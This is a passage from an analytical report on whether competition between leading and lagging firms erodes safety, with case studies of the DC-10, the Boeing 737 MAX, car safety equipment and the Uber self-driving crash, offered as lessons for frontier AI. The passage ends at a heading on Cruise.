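Fifteen days later Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, wrote a memorandum predicting that DC-10 cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His managers did not dispute the engineering. They worried that Convair might have to pay for the changes if it raised the matter, and did not send the memorandum to McDonnell Douglas.

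The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, recommended adding vents to relieve the pressure on the floor and fitting a lock that a handler could not force. The FAA could have required changes by issuing an airworthiness directive. Instead, its head, John Shaffer, agreed with McDonnell Douglas by telephone that the company would fix the door through service bulletins, which recommend changes to airlines but do not require them.

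On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door soon after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas had recorded the door as modified before delivery, but its workers had not made all the changes. The FAA then required a better lock, and in 1975 it ordered stronger floors or better venting on wide-bodied jets, including those made by McDonnell Douglas's competitors.

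Unlike de Havilland, McDonnell Douglas knew how its aircraft could fail, had seen it happen twice, and could have fixed the problem at modest cost. The race is a plausible motive, because an official directive in the summer of 1972 would have publicized the defect just as airlines were choosing between the DC-10 and the L-1011. But Convair was not competing with Lockheed to sell airliners, and its managers kept quiet because of a dispute over who would pay. Some of the failure to act would probably have happened without a race.

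Lockheed, the laggard, gave the L-1011 four separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, while McDonnell Douglas gave the DC-10 three. In 1989 an exploding engine disabled all three on a United Airlines DC-10, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people. But Lockheed had designed its hydraulics well before the engine delays put it behind, so the fourth system doesn't show how falling behind affects a company. It may simply show that Lockheed's engineers were more cautious. Lockheed still lost the race, selling only about 250 L-1011s before it gave up making airliners.

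### The 737 MAX: responding to a rival's new engine

By 2010, Boeing and the European company Airbus sold almost all large airliners. In December that year, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines, which Airbus expected to cut fuel use by about 15%. Boeing was considering replacing its own best-seller, the 737, with an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop.

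In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. It also ordered 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing's board approved it the following month, and the company named it the 737 MAX.

Updating an old design was quicker and cheaper than starting again. Airlines could keep much of their equipment, and pilots who already flew the 737 would need little extra training. An updated design could also avoid some newer safety rules. Since 1982, new types of airliner have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. An established company updating an old aircraft therefore faced lower minimum safety requirements than a new entrant with a new aircraft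 would have.

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground, so the larger new engines had little room under its wings. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose rise too easily in some unusual manoeuvres.

Boeing's solution was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two sensors, one on each side of the nose, measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

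The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows how many chances there were to notice the danger. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and judges the result catastrophic |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training |
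| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who also represents the FAA asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor |
| March 2016 | Boeing managers let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later the FAA, unaware of this, agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| May 2017 | The MAX enters service, about 16 months after the A320neo |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
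| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, killing all 157 people on board |

In both crashes a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The crashes killed 346 people on board, coincidentally the same number as the DC-10 crash near Paris.

### Avoiding the simulator

Boeing promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. It agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if regulators required simulator training.

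This gave engineers a reason to avoid anything pilots would have to learn about. In 2013 an engineer proposed a second, computer-based measure of airspeed, which Boeing's larger 787 already had. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The employees who played down MCAS that year had a similar concern.

A sales promise therefore affected safety in a way that the size of the safety budget alone would not have shown. Comparing the two sensors would have required little new hardware, since both were already on the aircraft. But it might have required new warnings or procedures and drawn regulators' attention to a system that Boeing wanted to present as minor.

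Boeing also seems to have believed that the system was safe enough. It expected pilots to recognise a malfunction and deal with it quickly, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem, and the crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use. The next day's pilots, who both had thousands of hours on 737s, did not find the solution in time. Boeing's defenders say the first flight shows that competent pilots could handle the fault, but it could equally show how easily they might fail to.

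### Did production pressure cause the crashes?

The House committee concluded that costs, schedule and production pressures had undermined the safety of the MAX. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from a testing programme for the aircraft's electronics. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the MAX factory, warned that rushed production was creating safety problems. Pierson later testified that he had suggested a temporary halt, as the military would do, and that the head of the 737 programme had replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

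Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's senior Republicans called it partisan. They preferred expert reviews, such as one the transportation secretary had commissioned. That review found in January 2020 that the certification system was broadly sound and that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee thought this showed that the regulations were inadequate.

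Some of the committee's evidence is weaker than it looks. Most large engineering projects have deadlines, including those that produce safe aircraft, and the committee did not show that Boeing's schedule was tighter than Airbus's. The head of the MAX programme said the clock was a way to generate excitement. Pierson's complaints were about the factory in 2018, years after Boeing had designed MCAS. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash.

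The evidence about training is stronger, because Boeing's own documents link specific engineering choices to the cost of certification and simulator sessions. The documents support the conclusion that Boeing's promise of minimal training made it less willing to examine and disclose a dangerous system, which is a narrower conclusion than the committee's. Competition with Airbus made that promise valuable, but Boeing would have had some reason to offer it even without the A320neo.

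### Boeing as leader and laggard

Whether this counts against the leader or the laggard depends on how the lead is measured. Boeing had built jet airliners for more than half a century, was rich and had a huge base of 737 customers, so it led Airbus in experience and was at least level with it overall. But Boeing was the laggard in the race to sell a re-engined short-haul jet, because Airbus had launched its aircraft about nine months earlier. American's order showed that even loyal customers might leave.

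Boeing is perhaps best described as an established leader defending its position against a rival that had moved first. It resembles the NASCAR drivers who crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals were close enough to overtake them. Boeing also had a realistic chance of catching up, and several of the race models predict the most risk-taking in that situation. A company with no hope of matching the A320neo might have taken the time to design a new aircraft.

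According to the theories of Klein, Leffler and Shavell, Boeing's wealth and reputation should have made it careful. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and by early 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. On a sale of 300 aircraft to Southwest, Boeing's penalty if the MAX required simulator training would have been $300 million, about a sixtieth as much. But the threat of losing billions after an accident can influence managers only if they think an accident might happen.

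Boeing's position has since weakened. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold it in place, which made Pierson's earlier complaints about production look more serious. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. That month, the A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered jet airliner in history. Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, and Airbus delivered 793.

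### Why aviation has been slow to adopt AI

In a 2020 study for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt interviewed people who work in the field and looked for signs that competition was pushing aviation companies to rush AI into aircraft. According to the summary in Gupta (2020), *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety, and some signs of a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI to plan routes, predict when parts would need maintenance and support human decisions, but not to control aircraft. Military aviation was even more cautious than civil aviation.

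Hunt's explanation is partly about money. Airlines have thin profit margins and would welcome automation that cut costs, but a crash can bring fines, cancelled orders and lasting damage to a company's reputation, as the MAX had just shown. A crash can also frighten passengers away from the whole industry, which gives companies a reason to share what they learn from accidents and to avoid competing over safety. When an Airbus advertisement seemed to imply that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

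Regulation explains the rest. Certification is slow and expensive, and regulators had not agreed on how a company could prove that an AI system was safe enough to control an aircraft. Companies were reluctant to invest in such systems until they knew the standards. This makes it hard to tell how careful companies would have been without the rules. People who work in aviation also have an interest in describing their industry as safe.

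The 737 MAX does not directly contradict Hunt's findings, because MCAS was conventional software rather than AI. But it was automation that could crash an aircraft, and Boeing put it into service despite nearly all the incentives that Hunt describes. Those incentives seem to work best when a technology is obviously new, because companies then expect regulators and the public to examine it closely. Boeing's employees had avoided much of that scrutiny by presenting MCAS as a small addition to existing technology.

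## Car makers and the adoption of safety equipment

Car makers have often been free to decide whether to fit a proven safety device, and public records show when many of them did. We can therefore compare their safety investment directly, whereas studies of airlines mostly compare accidents. The devices cost tens or hundreds of dollars per car and seldom delayed a launch, so this evidence is about whether companies will spend money on safety rather than whether they will accept delays.

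Market share is the easiest kind of lead to measure among car makers, but the price of a maker's cars or what buyers think its brand stands for might better predict how much it invests in safety.

### Ford's safety package of 1956

In 1955 General Motors (GM) had 51% of the American car market, Ford had 28% and Chrysler had 17%. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), the three companies responded differently when doctors and crash researchers concluded that seat belts would save many lives. Ford and Chrysler paid half the cost of Cornell University's research on crash injuries, and GM refused to contribute. GM's safety engineer also chaired an industry committee that decided belts were not essential for safe driving. He cited tests in which researchers had dropped drugged dogs strapped into a cage with window-washers' belts. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry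 never published it.

Ford compared 81 cars that had seat belts with 81 similar cars without them in similar accidents, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%. It made stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel standard on its 1956 models. Belts and dashboard padding were optional, and Ford supplied them at cost. Making belts standard would have cost about $25 a car, or $37.5 million in all, and Ford was unsure whether the public wanted them.

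Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, seems to have cared about safety for its own sake. He also needed something to advertise, because GM had restyled its Chevrolets while the Fords had hardly changed. Ford set aside a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, but it began to sell them as an option in late 1955. Ford, the laggard in sales, invested first and put pressure on GM, the leader, to follow.

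Ford's safety campaign was short. Chevrolet pulled ahead during the winter, and in January 1956 Ford's managers told their publicity staff to go back to promoting styling and performance. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to the Henry Ford museum's description of one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose slightly. Between 11% and 14% of Ford's customers ordered belts and 45% ordered padding, while only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. McNamara told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. Still, nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without the campaign, so the figures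 don't show that safety helped sales either.

Even drivers who had belts often did not wear them. Nash, a much smaller maker than Ford, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 but found a year later that only 1,000 were in use. Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat led to 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years, but this assumes that everyone would have had belts and nearly everyone would have worn them.

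Ronan also repeats a claim by the safety campaigner Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to stop advertising safety, because talk of crashes put people off driving. If this is true, GM's dominance made it less willing to promote safety, since with half the market it had the most to lose if advertisements made people nervous about cars in general.

### Volvo's belt and GM's airbags

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, a small car maker by American standards, designed the modern three-point belt, which crosses both the lap and the chest. In 1959 Volvo made it standard in the front seats of two models. According to Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives*, the company gave the patent away to the world. Competitors could therefore copy the design without paying for the research or a licence.

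Even so, the belt spread slowly. The German patent office (DPMA) writes in *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* that persuading Germans to always fasten their belts took a long time. The US government made belts compulsory in new cars from 1968, nearly a decade after Volvo's first belt. Secrecy and licence fees cannot explain the delay, so the more likely obstacles were cost and buyers' indifference.

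GM had resisted seat belts more than any other big American maker, yet it became the first to sell airbags in significant numbers. It offered them as an option on large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs between 1974 and 1976. GM was the clear market leader both when it resisted belts and when it sold airbags, so its rank cannot explain the change. It changed partly because its president, Ed Cole, believed in airbags, and partly because it expected the government to require some form of automatic protection.

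GM sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags. It blamed a lack of demand, while critics accused its dealers of making little effort to sell them. The option cost more than $200 and was available only on large cars, which an oil crisis had just made unpopular. Meanwhile, the government kept postponing its rule, partly because other makers objected. Ford's two most senior executives, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, had lobbied President Nixon in person against the rule in 1971. GM dropped the option after the 1976 models.

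### Chrysler changes its mind

Iacocca later moved to Chrysler, which had nearly gone bankrupt and still trailed GM and Ford. In 1984 the government ordered makers to phase in automatic protection, starting with the 1987 models. They could comply with airbags or with cheaper belts that fastened themselves. GM relied mainly on automatic belts at first. Chrysler began to make driver airbags standard in 1988, and by the 1990 model year it had them in all the cars it built in the United States. Iacocca advertised the airbags, although he had earlier been a prominent opponent of them.

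Like Ford in 1956, Chrysler was behind in sales and used safety to stand out. But regulation had made this much cheaper. Chrysler had to fit some kind of automatic protection anyway, so its voluntary investment was only the difference in cost between an airbag and an automatic belt. Mercedes-Benz had already made airbags standard in the United States a few years earlier, on much more expensive cars. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

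### The Pinto

Ford lagged in small cars in the late 1960s, when Volkswagen and Japanese makers were winning American customers. Ford responded with the Pinto, which went on sale in September 1970. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court called the Pinto "a rush project" in which styling came before engineering and dictated more of the design than usual.

The Ford Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests, prototypes leaked fuel after rear impacts at about 21 mph. The court cited evidence that changes costing $15.30 per car, which Ford did not adopt, would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 mph.

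How dangerous this made the Pinto is still disputed. In 1977 Mark Dowie blamed it in *Mother Jones* for at least 500 deaths by fire. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, counted 27 deaths in rear-end fires, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978. Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the car's overall record was ordinary for its size. In 1975 and 1976 there were about 310 deaths a year per million Pintos, compared with 313 for the Toyota Corolla and 374 for the Volkswagen Beetle. Schwartz also showed that a notorious Ford memo, which valued a life at $200,000, was about fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole industry and was not a decision about the Pinto's tank.

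Schwartz accepted that the Pinto did worse than average in rear-end fires, but these caused too few deaths to make much difference to the car's overall death rate. With roughly two million Pintos on the road, 310 deaths per million means about 600 deaths a year, while NHTSA counted an average of about four fire deaths a year. So the Pinto could have a normal death rate and still have a serious defect that Ford could have fixed cheaply.

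The Ford Pinto case fits the theory that laggards skimp on safety to catch up, but it is only one car. Other makers also put fuel tanks behind the rear axle, and no federal standard covered fuel leaks in rear impacts until the 1977 models, when Ford improved the Pinto to comply.

### Recalls and reputation

Recalls partly reflect how hard a firm looks for faults, as airlines' incident reports do, which limits their use for comparing many makers at once. Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee found in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004) that makers learned more from voluntary recalls than from those the regulator forced on them.

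*The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), by the same researchers, found that makers with better reputations for quality lost more market share after recalls. This supports Klein and Leffler's theory that a trusted firm has more to lose. But *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) found that large recalls improved reliability less at brands that already had high quality. Those brands may have been complacent or had less to fix. None of these studies tests whether a maker spends more on safety after it gains market share.

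### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) offers a better test. It uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't. Systems with both warning and braking cut rear-end crashes by half, according to research by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In 2015 and 2016, NHTSA and IIHS persuaded 20 makers, which together had over 99% of the US market, to promise to fit AEB to at least 95% of their new light vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022.

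Each maker reported its progress every year until it reached the target. The table lists makers by 2018 sales, which come from MarkLines' *Flash report, Sales volume, 2018* (2019). The other columns give the percentage of vehicles with AEB in production years ending in August. NHTSA published the 2017 figures, and IIHS announced the later ones, either alone or jointly with NHTSA.

| Maker | US sales, 2018 (thousands) | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
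|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 2,951 | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Ford | 2,485 | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Toyota | 2,427 | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 2,235 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Honda | 1,605 | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Nissan | 1,494 | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Subaru | 680 | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
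| Hyundai | 678 | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Kia | 590 | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 354 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 354 | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 311 | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Mazda | 300 | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Audi | 223 | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Tesla | 126 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
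| Jaguar Land Rover | 123 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Mitsubishi | 118 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Volvo | 98 | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Porsche | 57 | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Maserati | Not listed | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |

Makers that had reached the target could stop reporting, so some of the later figures repeat earlier ones.

### Sales rank, price and brand

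Car makers' sales ranks had little relationship to the share of their vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB). Across the 19 makers with separate sales figures, the rank correlation between sales and AEB share was −0.03 for the 2018 shares and about −0.2 for the 2020 shares. A correlation of 1 would mean that makers with higher sales always had higher AEB shares, and −1 that they always had lower ones. The 2020 correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few makers. In 2018, the four largest makers had AEB shares of 24%, 6%, 90% and 10%.

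Ranking car makers by the number of vehicles they equipped would have been misleading. In 2017 GM built more than 550,000 vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB), second only to Toyota, but these were only a fifth of its production, so it ranked twelfth by share.

Price segment was a better predictor at first. In 2017 the average share was 53% for the eight makers of mainly expensive cars (Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo, Audi, BMW, Maserati, Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover) and 21% for the other twelve. Price segment accounts for about a quarter of the variation between makers in 2017, but only about 5% in 2018. By 2020 the average share was 75% for the makers of mainly expensive cars and 78% for the rest.

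Part of this reversal comes from Jaguar Land Rover's reporting. According to a footnote in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), the company had AEB on some cars but had not reported that those cars met the pledge's requirements. Without Jaguar Land Rover, the 2020 average for expensive makers is 85%, so they may have kept a small advantage.

Price still doesn't explain which makers came last. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) shows that the four makers furthest from the target that year were Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover, all small luxury makers, and GM, the biggest seller in the country. Porsche belongs to the same group as Audi and Volkswagen, but in 2018 only 8% of its vehicles had automatic emergency braking, compared with 87% of Audi's and 69% of Volkswagen's. Porsche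 could presumably have used the group's technology, so it seems to have based its decision on what its customers wanted.

Brand position seems to explain Volvo's investment in safety, since the company has sold itself on safety for decades. The 68% share of its cars that met the pledge in 2017 understates that investment, because every Volvo had low-speed automatic braking but some lacked the warning that the pledge required. For other makers, this explanation may be circular, since a company may have a reputation for safety because it fits safety equipment early. Tesla was early partly because it could use a software update to add automatic braking to cars it had already sold.

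Several makers adopted safety equipment quickly while their market position barely changed. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) reports that the share of Ford's vehicles with automatic emergency braking rose from 6% to 65% in a year, and Hyundai's from 18% to 78%. Decisions about particular models, and perhaps the timing of redesigns, probably explain these jumps better than sales rank, price segment or brand does. Of those three, price segment was the best early predictor and sales rank was the worst.

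The deadline may have mattered most for the slowest makers. Stellantis went from 43% to 96% in the year before it, and GM from 73% to 98% in the year after. But nearly every maker had signed the pledge, so there is no comparison group to show what they would have done without it. The increases may also have come from cheaper sensors or from customers beginning to expect AEB.

### Protecting people outside the car

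A seat belt protects its wearer, who is often the buyer. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also protects people in the car ahead, and some versions protect pedestrians, who aren't paying for the car. The car makers' pledge to fit AEB did not require pedestrian detection, but many makers included it, partly to earn safety awards from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

The makers also gave themselves three more years to include pickups and vans between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, although heavier vehicles do more harm to whatever they hit. The target for these vehicles covered a maker's whole production, so a maker could reach 95% while leaving most of its heavy vehicles without AEB. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that GM had reached 95% with AEB on only 6% of its heavy vehicles. Ford had it on 78%, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan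 on all of theirs. Stellantis, which had it on 47% of its heavy vehicles, was the last to meet the overall target. It had AEB on all of them by August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

The pledge set a low standard. A system could pass by slowing a car by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a much stricter federal rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024. The rule requires new light vehicles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. The main industry association called the rule disastrous and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

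On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large makers to meet its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests on 2025 models, in which current systems struggled to avoid collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and makers had more than five years to prepare.

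Neither that 90% figure nor the test results show whether makers could comply by 2029. The 90% includes systems that meet only the pledge's much lower standard, and makers have had little reason to meet the 2029 standard early. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, which is open for public comment for 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register.

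## Driverless cars: Waymo, Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Driverless cars resemble frontier AI more closely than airliners or airbags do. The product is mostly software, the potential rewards are large, and companies began testing on public roads while governments were still deciding on the rules. The testing also endangers people who are not the companies' customers, such as pedestrians.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and still belongs mainly to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its own self-driving unit in 2015. GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. Tesla promised driverless taxis for years before opening a small service in 2025.

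### Who was ahead, and when

An early measure of progress was the average distance a test car drove before its human operator had to take over. In California, Waymo's cars managed about 5,600 miles and Cruise's 1,250, according to an article by Timothy Lee that The Lowdown Blog (2018) reposted. Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles in Arizona. The true gap was probably smaller, because companies counted takeovers differently, but no plausible correction would close it. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* points out that Google left out many thousands of routine takeovers a year.

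Cruise later came much closer to Waymo's mileage. It had driven more than five million miles by October 2023, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on its investigation of the company, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The Verge reported that Waymo's 2023 safety data covered 7.1 million driverless miles.

| Date | Waymo | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | About 5,600 miles between takeovers | Cruise 1,250, Uber below 13 |
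| December 2018 | Opens a robotaxi service in Arizona | Uber has shelved its plans for one |
| June 2022 | Already carries the public in driverless cars near Phoenix | Cruise starts charging for driverless rides in San Francisco |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million driverless miles | Cruise has more than 5 million miles |
| Mid-2025 | About 250,000 rides a week | Cruise has closed, and Tesla starts with about a dozen cars |
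| June 2026 | 270 million driverless miles | None close in driverless miles in the United States |

Uber was far behind in the race when it had its worst crash, but Cruise was nearly level with Waymo when it had its own. Cruise had been ahead in one important city, San Francisco, where Waymo could not charge for driverless rides until August 2023, 14 months after Cruise.

### What Uber's car did in Tempe

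On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

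| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
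| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, since it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

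Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would slow gently, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also found in a track test that the system would avoid the pedestrian or slow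 the car considerably.

That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also held Uber partly responsible, because people are known to be bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the footage.

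Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. The second took notes on the software and could also spot a hazard or a colleague looking at her phone. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

### Was Uber cutting corners to catch Waymo?

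Uber's leaders thought they were in a race. In February 2016 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had just left Google, texted Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that "second place is first looser" [sic]. Kalanick agreed, according to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*. Levandowski later wrote that they should look for "all the shortcuts we can find", and Quartz published notes from the same period that record Kalanick asking for "cheat codes". These documents came out when Waymo sued Uber for stealing trade secrets, so Waymo's lawyers chose them to make Uber look bad. They show how the two men thought about the contest, but neither man mentions the brakes or the operators in them.

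Both men had also left before Uber removed the second operator. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017, and Kalanick resigned as chief executive a month later. The new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, considered closing the self-driving unit. According to a New York Times investigation cited by Boing Boing (2018), the Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Employees told Business Insider that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress him. The unit also aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, according to Autofile (2018).

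So the immediate pressure may have come from inside Uber. But it is hard to separate from the pressure of competition, because Khosrowshahi would have had less reason to close a unit that was level with Waymo.

Of Uber's safety decisions, removing the second operator has the strongest link to the race. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road, and Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that it doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log. Uber gave up a precaution and could test faster as a result, as the theory of the desperate laggard predicts. But Waymo also sometimes used a single operator. In June 2018 one of its test cars crashed in California after the only person in it reportedly fell asleep.

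It is less clear that haste explains the emergency braking. Uber had a real technical problem, but after the crash it changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on the brakes, and had Volvo's system running alongside its own when it resumed testing nine months later. It could have done this earlier had it been willing to spend the time. Uber saved very little time or money by not having a safety division, and inexperience explains that gap at least as well as haste does.

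The best comparison between leader and laggard comes from Robbie Miller, an Uber manager who had worked on Google's cars. Five days before the crash, he emailed executives and lawyers to warn that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He wrote that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its whole fleet for weeks over such behaviour, according to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. MyJoyOnline reports that he recommended cutting Uber's fleet by up to 85%.

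Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list only 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. But those records cover only cars that were driving themselves, and Miller blamed the operators as well as the software. His comparison with Waymo is one man's opinion, though few people had seen both companies from the inside.

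Regulation does not explain why Waymo and Uber behaved differently, because both tested in Arizona under the same rules. The state did not require companies to apply before testing, and the federal government offered only voluntary guidance. Weak oversight allowed Uber to test as it did, and the NTSB criticised Arizona for it.

Uber itself escaped criminal charges, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber sold the self-driving unit in December 2020.

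### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

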